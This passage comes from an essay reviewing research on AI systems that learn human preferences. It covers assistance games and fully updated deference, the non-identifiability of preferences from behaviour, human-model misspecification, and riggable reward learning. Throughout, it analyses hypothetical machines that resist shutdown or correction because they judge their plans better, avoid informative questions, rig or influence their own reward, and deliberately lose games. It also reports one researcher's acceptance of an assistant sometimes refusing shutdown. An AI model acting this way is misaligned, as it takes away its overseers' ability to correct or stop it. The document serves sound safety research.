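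The robot assumes that the person plays as if building alone. It therefore expects someone who wants the true shape always to put the next block at the side, and someone who wants the other shape to do so half the time. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 for the true shape and sees the person put a block at the side, that probability rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. This is still below a half, so the robot puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, with the same result. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move by the person can correct it.

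The paper's remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. The robot would then expect a person who wanted the other shape to put a block on top, the less ambiguous choice, so a block at the side would identify the true shape however unlikely the robot had thought it. The paper proves that one such exchange is enough in games where every goal has an action that can identify it. A two-shape building task is very different from a superintelligent machine, and a longer task might have given the person more chances. But the example does show that Russell's condition on the prior is not enough by itself. The robot gave the true shape a 30% chance, but the person still failed because the robot's model of the human was wrong and the task ended before the error could be discovered.

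### If the machine is right, does it matter?

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, has defended the uncertainty approach against Yudkowsky's example, in which the machine gives the true human utility function a probability of zero. Vendrov argues that everyone agrees this would be fatal, but that it is a fault in the prior and has nothing to do with deference. He therefore assumes that the true function is one of the three candidates and asks whether any problem remains.

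In all three cases, the machine refuses to shut down because it believes it would do better than people, by their own standards. If it is right, shutting it down would be bad for people. More capable machines should be wrong less often, but Vendrov admits that a powerful machine can still have false beliefs, for instance if developers select systems for getting things done and neglect whether they are well calibrated. He considers this a serious worry, but a different one from Yudkowsky's.

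A commenter replied that the machine's standard partly determines what counts as a mistake. The paperclip machine isn't wrong by its own standard when it makes paperclips, so greater intelligence won't make it stop. This is a good reply to the claim that capability will solve the problem, but Vendrov had already excluded such machines by assuming that the truth was among the candidates.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, objected to assuming that the learning procedure would give the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers expect that nobody will find such a procedure, and they want corrigibility because it might save them from having to find one. The argument about fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about utility doesn't remove that need, since the machine defers reliably only if its designers have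 already found such a procedure.

Christiano also saw two ways to remain optimistic: believing that the limit is so far away that machines will keep deferring for as long as it matters, or directly tackling the remaining difficulties of learning values. He understood from a conversation with Russell that Russell hoped cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that people would always have a human model good enough for the machines of the time. Christiano found this mostly plausible as a short-term stopgap, or if AI automated much of the cognitive science. Vendrov answered that they hardly disagreed, and that a good enough solution would be valuable because it would let people safely use more capable systems and gain time.

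Shah replied to the circularity objection that a fixed endpoint is harmless if it is the right one, and he reasons similarly about shutdown. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents were dead, parents perfectly devoted to the toddler's interests wouldn't kill themselves. Shah therefore doesn't mind if an ideal assistant sometimes refuses to be switched off. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* calls such an AI "aligned but not corrigible" and adds that it needn't learn everything. A household robot that cleans fairly regularly is fine, even if it never discovers the ideal schedule.

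Shah uses arithmetic to support the claim that the assistant would get the endpoint right. The example is a superintelligent assistant that has billions of years to improve the universe. A thousand years is a millionth of a billion years, so spending that long to learn a single bit about what people want would be worthwhile as long as the bit had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything afterwards. An assistant that reasoned this way would keep investigating long after a person had lost patience.

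This is a strong answer to the claim that an assistant will settle for a rough guess because evidence is hard to get, but it assumes that the assistant is very patient. In an assistance game, the discount factor γ sets how patient the assistant is. If γ were 0.99 per year, a one-year delay would lose 1% of the total value, so the bit would need about a 1% chance of doubling the rest to justify the wait. A thousand-year delay would lose nearly all the value. The designers choose γ, and a poor choice could make the assistant stop investigating early.

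If the assistant's model of humans is faulty, even a thousand years of evidence would only make it more confident in applying that model. Shah accepts this and lists the narrow margin for error as a drawback of assistance games. He is unsure how narrow the margin is, because with almost any reasonable model of humans, the assistant would have plenty of evidence that people don't want to be murdered. Christiano also thinks this is obvious, but he concludes that a machine that kills people is unlikely to do so because it is uncertain about their wishes, so making it more uncertain may not address the main danger.

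### When people ask the machine to stop

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the claim that capable machines will resist being switched off when it matters most. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe require a machine that avoids shutdown when its actions are about to cause the catastrophe and people are asking it to stop, not just one that sometimes avoids shutdown.

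Thorstad challenges a theorem by another philosopher, Elliott Thornley. Thornley proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy six assumptions, and it prefers what would happen if nobody pressed its off switch, it will reliably prevent people from pressing the switch. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not whether it has tampered with the switch. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person can ask the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than not, but will drop it when he asks.

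According to Thorstad, a request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, particularly if the person can express how worried they are. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences also won't be indifferent between complying with the request and evading it. Anyone who expects resistance must therefore assume that the agent is badly confused about what people want, or largely unconcerned with it, even after an emphatic warning. Thorstad thinks such an agent is very different from one that just doesn't always do what people want.

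Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to doubt the part about evidence. A fully updated machine thinks it already knows why people are alarmed, so it may learn very little from a warning. If it values human survival, a credible warning of extinction should still make it stop and check. But it might be sure that the people warning it are mistaken, and many bad outcomes fall short of extinction.

The second change, the agent's dislike of evading a request, doesn't depend on uncertainty. Suppose the gardening robot learns that its owner cares strongly about having the final say over the garden, so that evading a request would take 0.4 off any score. Staying on to learn is then worth only 0.55, so the robot shuts down, which is worth 0.6. It would do so even if it had nothing left to learn about flowers and lawns. Christiano similarly suggested that a machine might learn fairly easily that people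 want it to remain correctable, in which case full updating wouldn't be a big problem.

This seems to be the best reply to Yudkowsky, and it makes his conclusion less general, because a fully updated machine can keep deferring if it has learned to value deference. But people don't value having the final say above everything else, so the machine would still overrule them when enough was at stake. A learning process that got other important things wrong might also have got the value of deference wrong.

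### No margin for error

A machine's designers can never be sure that its fully updated utility will be right. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it will be disastrously wrong, making the machine's plans worth 0 to them instead of 0.95. Suppose also that they would recognise this in time to switch the machine off and manage without it, which is worth 0.6. A machine that resists shutdown is then worth 0.855 to them, and one that always accepts it is worth 0.915. These figures are the same as for the robot that thought staying on might be harmful, which asked permission because it shared its owner's doubt.

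A machine that has fully updated lacks this doubt. It may be unsure about many facts, but it judges how its plans will turn out by its own utility function, which values them at 0.95. Yudkowsky considered how to give it this doubt. It would have to believe that its reasoning about its goal will reach the wrong answer even after it has allowed for people's alarm, and that shutting down is the one exception. But any alarm it can understand is evidence, and after updating on that evidence it will again expect its plans to be good.

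He compares this belief to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. A man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who is excellent at predicting people's choices, has told him that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the man's situation, and Yudkowsky suggested they might be a place to start, but he had no design to offer.

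Uncertainty about preferences therefore keeps a machine open to correction only under certain conditions. The machine has a reason to let people decide while it expects their decisions to reflect something it can't learn more easily another way. Once it no longer expects that, it may resist only corrections that would have made things worse for people, provided its fully updated utility is right. If that utility is wrong and doesn't happen to give enough weight to people having a say, the machine will resist the correction they need.

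## Whether the specification problem returns in the learning rule

A machine's fully updated utility depends on what its owner does, but also on the prior, the human model and the rule for whose behaviour counts as evidence, which its designers wrote before it observed the owner. The machine takes all three as given, much as a standard-model machine takes its objective as given. Critics conclude that this only moves the specification problem. As Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten, "we've kicked the can up a meta-level". Designers now have to correctly hard-code, on the first attempt, the rules for working out a person's preferences, which is the same difficulty they wanted to avoid with the preferences themselves.

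The rule about whose behaviour counts is easy to overlook. A household robot hears its owner, the owner's four-year-old and the television, and it cannot work out from what it hears which of them it is supposed to serve. Specifying the owner still leaves a choice about which preferences to count. In a summary of *Human Compatible*, Rohin Shah mentions that the self that lives through an experience and the self that remembers it may have different preferences. The designers have to choose between these selves or write a rule for choosing.

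### One behaviour, three explanations

The human model causes a deeper difficulty. Suppose a chess player can either checkmate her opponent in one move or resign. She gives checkmate, and does so whenever she gets the chance. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of winning | Value of losing | How she chooses | Predicted move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest value | Checkmate |
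| Anti-rational | −1 | +1 | Takes the option with the lowest value | Checkmate |
| Built in | 0 | 0 | Gives checkmate by reflex, whatever its value | Checkmate |

Checkmate has a probability of 1 under each explanation, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A robot that starts by assigning each explanation a probability of one third will still do so after a thousand games. Helping her win then has an expected utility of ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 0 = 0, so the robot has no reason to help her.

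The robot also has no reason to ask her what she wants. A rational player who wants to win says so. An anti-rational player who wants to lose gives the answer that serves her worst, so she also says she wants to win. The third player may say it by reflex. The robot would therefore learn nothing by asking, although it is as uncertain as it could be.

Stuart Russell told a version of this story about the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. It is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing the best move. On this reading, he jumped up and down after a win because his attempts to look unhappy also came out reversed.

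Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the general result. They call the link between preferences and behaviour a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. Every planner p has a reversed planner −p, which returns for any reward function the policy that p would return for its negative. Giving −R to −p therefore produces the same policy as giving R to p, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same behaviour from opposite preferences. A planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy fits every reward function. Without some assumption about the planner, then, behaviour doesn't rule out any preferences.

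More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes complete data on what the person would do in every situation. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes no choices. Others shrink when the machine observes the person in more varied environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences, cites a proof that a reward function learned from sufficiently different environments can transfer to new ones even when the data don't fully identify it. But such results assume that the planner is known.

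### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists also face endless theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann considered whether a machine could do the same. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Any explanation of a person's behaviour must generate that behaviour when the planner is run on the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. The reflex explanation is barely longer than that program, because it only adds an instruction to ignore the reward, which is set to 0. Another very short explanation gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This is the same contrived function that makes a dishwasher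 a maximiser, and it treats all of the person's mistakes as intentional.

A sensible explanation has to record which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and they ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture that details like these make the sensible explanation longer than the silly ones. If they are right, a machine that favours simple explanations will favour the silly ones.

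The argument about the reversed twin doesn't need the conjecture, since the twin is the original plus a couple of minus signs. Even a small difference in length can matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. A ten-bit difference would make one twin about a thousand times as likely as the other. But which twin is shorter depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the single character "0", but they would need to know already which explanation was correct.

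One reader objected that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person competently pursuing good outcomes from one pursuing bad outcomes with perfect incompetence. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, replied that "Agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation people adopt for some purpose rather than a fact about the world. If so, Russell's proposal loses some of its appeal, because "whatever this person prefers" seemed to be a fixed description whose content came entirely from the person. On Armstrong's view, the designers supply part of that content by interpreting the person's behaviour.

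### Minimal rationality

Russell isn't worried by Kasparov's imaginary twin. He says that the philosopher Donald Davidson discussed such reversals under the name *radical interpretation*, and that taking them seriously would make the word "preference" meaningless. Nobody would say that a player who resigns every time he could checkmate in one move wants to win. If someone is offered a lump of coal or a $1,000 bill and takes the money, they prefer the money.

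He therefore proposes that the machine assume *minimal rationality*, his term for the idea that when a choice is obvious, people will generally make it. The machine can start with easy cases and work towards harder ones. For example, the champion Go player Lee Sedol made losing moves against the program AlphaGo. A machine that assumed minimal rationality could learn from Lee's moves in simple positions that he is trying to win, and then recognise his losing moves as errors.

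This assumption eliminates the second and third rows of the table, and it is hard to doubt. But the designers have to supply it, because Kasparov's behaviour can't confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*. They think people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. When the interviewer raised their paper, Russell said he didn't think he and Armstrong radically disagreed. Both accept that the learning rule must contain something that didn't come from the data, so the remaining question is how much.

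The obvious choices of learning rule may not be enough. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, imagines a patient who fears pain and so refuses a treatment that would be good for them overall. A machine built on the economist's account of preferences may infer that the patient "really" wants the treatment, and then manipulate or force them into having it. Wright prefers a machine that models people as Immanuel Kant did, as agents who set their own ends. It would respect the refusal first and then help with the fear. The two machines could have the same facts about the patient, including how frightened the patient is, and still reach different conclusions about what the patient wants. Designers who want the machine Wright prefers therefore have to build in the Kantian account.

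### A human model that is slightly wrong

A flawed human model might be tolerable if small flaws led only to small errors. Sometimes they do.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies machines that are wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

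This gets worse as the robot sees more purchases. To use made-up numbers, suppose the robot starts with a 10% probability that the shopper cares about packaging. It expects a shopper who cares about packaging to buy the flashy packet 95% of the time, and one who wants value for money to buy it 5% of the time. After one purchase, that probability rises to 68%, and after two it is nearly 98%. But the purchases aren't evidence either way, because the shopper saw only the flashy packet and would have bought it in either case.

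Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of mistake about the available options. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred how much the person minded the lava and the time taken. For every kind of mistake, the median loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its route. For some kinds, the effects cancelled out on average.

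The worst results came when the robot wrongly assumed the person could have shown it the best route, and the person also had options the robot had overlooked. The worst losses could then be ten times as large as those under the two most similar kinds of mistake. In the extreme case, the robot interprets the person's best available demonstration as the worst they could have given, so it learns the opposite of what they want. A natural misunderstanding also caused trouble. The simulated person took "goal" to mean the place where a route has to end, and so considered only routes that ended there, all of which crossed lava. The robot treated the goal as just one feature among several, so it assumed the person had considered a route that avoided the lava and had rejected it.

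In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse every kind of error in the human model at once. In their set-up, the person follows one model, while the machine assumes another and finds the reward function that would explain the person's behaviour if its assumption were true. They measure the resulting error in the reward function on a scale from 0, where the learned and true reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite.

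If the machine is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor, the error can reach about 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. A loan shows roughly why. Suppose someone values next year's money at 0.95 of this year's, and so doesn't care whether they receive 1,000 now and repay 1,053 in a year. A machine that assumes 0.96 will explain their indifference by inferring that the repayment feels like losing only 1,042. If it later uses that inference with the correct 0.95, it will expect the loan to leave the person about 10 better off. This error grows in proportion to the loan, and the person would be indifferent to a loan of any size on these terms, so their behaviour puts no limit on the error. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for machines that are slightly wrong about how the world responds to a person's actions.

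They also prove that, for any human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with preferences, tiny differences in behaviour can correspond to almost opposite reward functions. Someone with a very slight preference for tea over coffee might choose tea 50.25% of the time, while someone with an equally slight preference for coffee might choose tea 49.75% of the time. A machine whose estimate for the first person was half a percentage point too low would get their preference backwards.

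That sounds worse than it is, because neither person would mind much about getting the wrong drink. The error scale ignores how strongly people feel, and Skalse and Abate accept that less strict measures might allow weaker guarantees. Their results also describe what can happen across all possible reward functions, not what usually happens. Designers could exclude the reward functions that cause problems, but they would have to avoid excluding the true one.

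Some errors in the human model do no harm. The standard model of a noisy chooser has a parameter for how random people's choices are, and Skalse and Abate note that getting it wrong only rescales the learned rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that if the person behaves as the human model would predict for someone with slightly different preferences, the learned reward function transfers to new situations about as well as the person's own behaviour does.

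The two papers are consistent. For common models of noisy choice, Skalse and Abate show that the learned reward is guaranteed to be close to the true one only if the person behaves like someone with similar preferences. Slips of attention may meet this condition, but the shopper's purchases looked like those of someone with quite different tastes. A longer follow-up, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concludes that nobody will ever realistically eliminate these problems, except possibly in very narrow domains.

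Confusing means with ends is an especially easy mistake to make. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), present a result by Marklund and colleagues that we can illustrate with a concert-goer. Ordinary days are worth 0 to her. About every 50 days, she has a chance to spend a day queuing for tickets, which is worth −1, and the next day she attends a concert, which is worth 100. She averages about 1.9 a day. A machine observes her gladly joining each queue and infers that queuing is worth 5. It therefore estimates that her present life is worth about 2 a day and that permanent queuing would be worth 5, so it keeps her in the queue, where she gets −1 a day for ever, the worst result any policy could give her.

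Something similar happened in an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. People compared short clips of play, and a program learned a reward function from their choices. Climbing a ladder is a step towards a key, so people liked clips of climbing, and the trained player got stuck at the top of the ladder. The repair is simple once someone has spotted the error. Van Roy describes a corrected model of human choices, in which people judge a clip partly by how promising its last moment is.

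### When the error removes deference

If a machine with a wrong objective still let people stop it, designers could correct their mistakes as they appeared. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a small game to show that the designers' mistakes can also produce a machine that doesn't let people stop it.

A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one whose value depends on θ, an unknown fact about the human. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, so that the machine values the risky action at 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. Both values are greater than 1, so the machine then takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. In 5% of cases the machine has the error and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the game's expected value by 2.5.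 The remaining cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative however well the human plays.

Carey then adds a shutdown command, worth 0. The command makes no difference, because the faulty machine estimates that the risky action is worth at least 2. Even if the machine is completely uncertain about θ, it doesn't defer, because both of its hypotheses favour the risky action.

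The theorems about the off-switch game don't apply, because they require the machine's beliefs about the human to be correct. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell makes the more basic claim that a robot that solves an assistance game won't leave people worse off, but only "under certain assumptions about the support and bias of the robot's prior". The support is the set of hypotheses that the prior doesn't rule out.

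Carey argues that a shutdown button should depend on one small piece of verified code rather than on the whole prior, because people need the button most when everything else has gone wrong. In his game, if programmers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown command, the human's expected gain is 0.9. But this works only as long as the machine can't avoid the situations in which the button is available, and the faulty machine does avoid them when Carey gives it a way to.

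According to Shah, Russell suggests in *Human Compatible* that a machine could avoid giving any hypothesis a probability of zero by starting with fairly simple hypotheses and adding more when those explain the evidence badly. It might eventually consider every hypothesis a computer could represent. Carey's machine would then have a chance of discovering the correct sign. Shah thinks this could work in principle, although the computation may be infeasible and it is unclear how such a machine would cope with preferences that change. He considers Carey's criticism worrying only if designers can't even find a reasonable prior over reward functions, which he calls "quite a strong claim".

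Shah is probably right about the prior over reward functions, but the same remedy may not work for the human model. He seems to recognise this when he says that a wrong observation model could still cause trouble. A prior over everything computable normally favours short programs, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about such priors. Given every possible reward function and every possible planner, the machine would again consider Kasparov's twin and have no evidence against him. Designers must therefore let the machine consider a wide range of things people might want, while restricting its hypotheses about how wants lead to actions.

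### Letting people explain themselves

Machines can watch people's choices, but people also say what they want, complain, and admit their mistakes. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof of why this might matter. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same record of a person's past, but the best action differs between them. A machine that has only the record must respond the same way in both, so its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 1, and in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time, however long the record is. The paper adds that reliable statements of preference can distinguish the worlds, as can interventions or justified restrictions on which worlds are possible.

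Speech helps most when a person's behaviour is careless. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may hold the cup level every time but pay no attention to how close it comes to a laptop. The robot can't tell whether they are indifferent to the laptop or just weren't thinking about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies such uneven demonstrations. Its robot states the preferences it has inferred in plain language, which lets the person see what it has misunderstood. People can correct "I think you don't mind coffee near the laptop" much more easily than a table of numbers.

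Conversation can also supply some of the normative assumptions. When a chess player says "I shouldn't have moved my queen", she tells the machine that the move was a mistake, which her moves alone could never show. The designers then don't have to list human errors themselves, but they must still assume that she usually means what she says, because an anti-rational player would say the same thing.

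This is a modest assumption, and people rely on it all the time, but it doesn't always lead to the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values vary with the order of the questions, so a rule that relies on self-report needs a way to choose which report counts. Sometimes people don't know their own preferences. Russell has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he can't tell a machine whether he would like it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on correcting for human error assumed that people's behaviour follows a fixed policy, and it studies people who are still learning. A machine that assumed someone's first week of chess moves reflected settled preferences could mistake a beginner's errors for what that person wants.

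### The square root

Russell rejects the complaint that learning preferences only moves the specification problem into the learning rule. Someone asked to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head makes real progress if they instead write down an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct. Russell told Alexander that by the critics' argument, "no progress has ever occurred" in computer science.

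Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that a rule that could correctly learn all human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that nobody knows such a rule, and that it may be longer than twenty lines of code. He also said that if people try to state one in English, either it will be too vague to mean anything or he will be able to show how it would kill them.

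So they agree that a good rule would be shorter than its result. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) supports this by arguing that human values have a structure that lets us predict unfamiliar ones from familiar ones. For example, we know that people want to avoid a catastrophe nobody has ever mentioned, because it would destroy things they already care about. A machine that understood these connections would need far less evidence than one that had to learn the value of each outcome separately.

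But a short rule may still be hard to get right, as finding a square root illustrates. A standard method for finding the square root of 2 starts with any positive guess y and repeatedly replaces it with (y + 2/y)/2. A guess of 1 becomes 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.4142. Even a guess of 100 reaches 1.4142 in nine steps. The method corrects the starting guess, much as learning corrects a prior that doesn't rule out the truth.

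If the programmer divides by 3 instead of 2, the method still converges from any positive guess, but to 1. More steps only bring it closer to the wrong answer, just as more purchases made the robot surer about the peanuts. The programmer can catch the error by squaring 1 and seeing that the result isn't 2.

That check requires a definition of success that doesn't depend on the algorithm. For preferences, the nearest equivalent is to ask people whether the machine has understood them, but their answers are more behaviour that someone has to interpret. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that any method of eliciting preferences embeds assumptions about what is worth caring about, such as whether individual consumption matters more than collective goods. If that is right, two well-designed methods may disagree about the same people, and neither can serve as a neutral check on the other.

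*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes a similar point about methods in general. A procedure for deciding whether a model is adequate must specify what to check and what counts as adequate, so it "inherits the original problem one level up". This is true, but the inherited problem can be much smaller. The assumption that people usually take $1,000 over a lump of coal is far easier to get right than a complete list of what they want.

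A rule is easier to specify than its result when the missing information will arrive while the machine is running, and when designers can test the rule on cases where they already know the answer. Preference learning meets the first condition well. King Midas forgot to mention food in his wish, but a machine with almost any sensible model of human behaviour would learn that he values food by watching him eat dinner every evening. It could learn most other things that people visibly care about in the same way, and leaving such things out is what makes written objectives so dangerous.

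It meets the second condition only in part. Designers can test a learning rule on chess players who want to win and shoppers who will explain their purchases, and they can fix the errors they find, as researchers did after the program got stuck on the ladder. They can't test it in the same way on choices that nobody has faced yet, or on cases like Wright's patient, where people disagree about the right answer. Minimal rationality also gives the least guidance in those cases.

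The objection is therefore right that a machine that learns preferences can still pursue a wrong objective, but wrong that its designers are no better off. They are much less likely to leave out something important. However, a single mistake in the model of human behaviour can distort everything the machine learns.

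## When preferences change or can be influenced

Even a machine with a perfect model of human behaviour could serve someone badly if that person's preferences changed. In a standard assistance game, θ, which represents what the human wants, never changes. But Russell acknowledges in *If We Succeed* that human preferences are plastic, meaning that experience changes them, and points out that newborn babies have nothing like the preferences of adults. He suspects that children acquire theirs by something like inverse reinforcement learning, adopting whatever preferences would explain the behaviour of the people around them.

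Russell is left with two open questions. One is whether a machine should help the person who exists in 2022, the person they will have become by 2035, or some average over time. The other is how to stop a machine from gradually moulding people's preferences until they are easier to satisfy. He compares this to the way culture and propaganda make people comply with existing power structures.

The conflict needn't take years to appear. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, describes a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it goes against one of her instructions.

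"Whatever this person prefers" may not refer to one thing, even at a single moment. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values coexist in the same person and often conflict. People also construct some preferences while they are choosing. For instance, they view a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor gives the survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate, and after a difficult choice they often value the chosen option more. A machine that asks people what they want may therefore help create the preferences they report.

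### Two kinds of updating

A gardening robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want a lawn or a flower bed. In May the owner asks for a lawn. If they wanted one all along, only the robot's beliefs have changed, and any flowers it planted in April were a mistake. If they wanted flowers until last week, when they saw a neighbour's lawn, the robot's target has changed, and the April flowers were what the owner wanted at the time.

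The designers have to decide how the robot should treat changes in its owner's preferences. If its value criterion is whatever the owner preferred on the day it started work, its target is fixed and it only revises its beliefs about that target. If the owner begs for a pond ten years later, the robot treats this as weak evidence about what they wanted ten years ago. The robot also has a reason to stop the designers from moving the date forward, as it would with any change to a fixed criterion.

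Suppose instead that the criterion is whatever the owner prefers at the time. The robot now follows the owner's changes of mind, but it can also cause them. If it can score 9 a year for an owner who likes gravel and only 6 for one who loves roses, it can raise its score by putting the owner off roses. The charge of circularity is literally true of this robot, because its objective depends on the owner's preferences and those depend on what the robot does.

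### A machine that would rather not know

In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong analyses machines that learn their values while acting on them. In his main example, "Cake or Death", named after a comedy sketch, an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns a 50% probability to each of two possibilities, that it should value cakes or that it should value deaths. It can ask someone which is correct, and the answer will settle the matter.

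A naive version of this agent judges its future actions by its present, half-and-half values, so one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it will do one or the other with equal probability, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths, which are worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. The painting robot made the same mistake when it treated its initial averages as a known objective, and the same correction works here. If the agent judges each outcome by the values it would hold by then, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

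This correction does not fix a second version of the problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its learning rule changes its values only when it hears the answer. Asking is now worth 1. If it stays silent, its values remain half-and-half, so causing three deaths is still worth 1.5 and it avoids asking. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and silence 1.5, so it would go to some trouble to ask even though it already knew the answer.

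A machine that follows Bayes' rule about a matter of fact can't get into this position. Armstrong wants a machine's values to have the same property, which he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. It requires that no action change the expected future probability that a given utility function is correct. He then shows that conserving this average is not enough, because an agent could keep "cake" and "death" equally likely while avoiding a reliable source who would tell it that whichever is harder to make is the right one. The condition therefore has to hold given any fact.

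The painting robot behaved well because the owner's favourite colour was settled before the call and nothing the robot did could change it. Dewey's formula for a value learner doesn't include this condition. It accepts any rule that turns histories into probabilities, and the agent that avoids the question is maximising the same kind of function V that led the painting robot to phone the owner.

### Rigging and influence

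Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this difference into two definitions. They describe a learning process as a rule that gives each complete history h a probability for every reward function R. The process is *unriggable* if the reward function the machine expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. It is *uninfluenceable* if its probabilities are simply beliefs about facts that the machine can't change:

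P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The sum is over possible environments μ, each of which specifies how the world would respond to anything the machine might do. The machine can find out which environment it is in but can't choose which one that is.

In the paper's running example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker, which earns a reward of 10, or a doctor, which is harder and earns 1. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final.

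| What the parents would say | Kind of learning process | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides whose opinion counts, but doesn't change the odds |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", as the child knows | Riggable | Decides the career |

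In the last row, the child asks the mother because satisfying her answer earns 10 and satisfying the father's earns 1. It would still ask her if doing so carried a penalty of 1, because 9 is more than 1. Yet judged by either career's reward function, asking her would then be exactly 1 point worse than asking the father, so the child would be accepting a certain loss to get the answer that earns it more. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

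They also trained a simple program in the child's place. It moved around a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope, and lost 0.1 points for each step. When only the mother would say "banker", the program learned to walk to her and back before collecting the money. This scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", it learned to take the money without asking either of them. That was worth 4.9 by its own unresolved values, but −0.1 by the answer the parents would have given.

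Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a machine can't expect to shift its own beliefs about a settled fact in a particular direction. But some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is meant to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The rewarded side is still equally likely to be white or black, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program makes the swap and then deliberately loses.

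A partial converse also holds. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, using a larger set of environments and sometimes rather odd reward functions. The chess program therefore has an uninfluenceable counterpart that also loses games on purpose. Making a process uninfluenceable does not guarantee good behaviour, so designers still have to tie the reward to the right facts.

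A standard assistance game ties the reward to θ, which nobody can change during play. Real preferences can be changed, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest tying the reward to a counterfactual, something that would have happened in other circumstances. In their example, a machine that has to maximise the reward function someone sealed in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its target. If the target is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the machine can write the contents itself. If the target is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the machine on, the machine learns nothing about the target from what it writes itself, so the learning process is uninfluenceable again.

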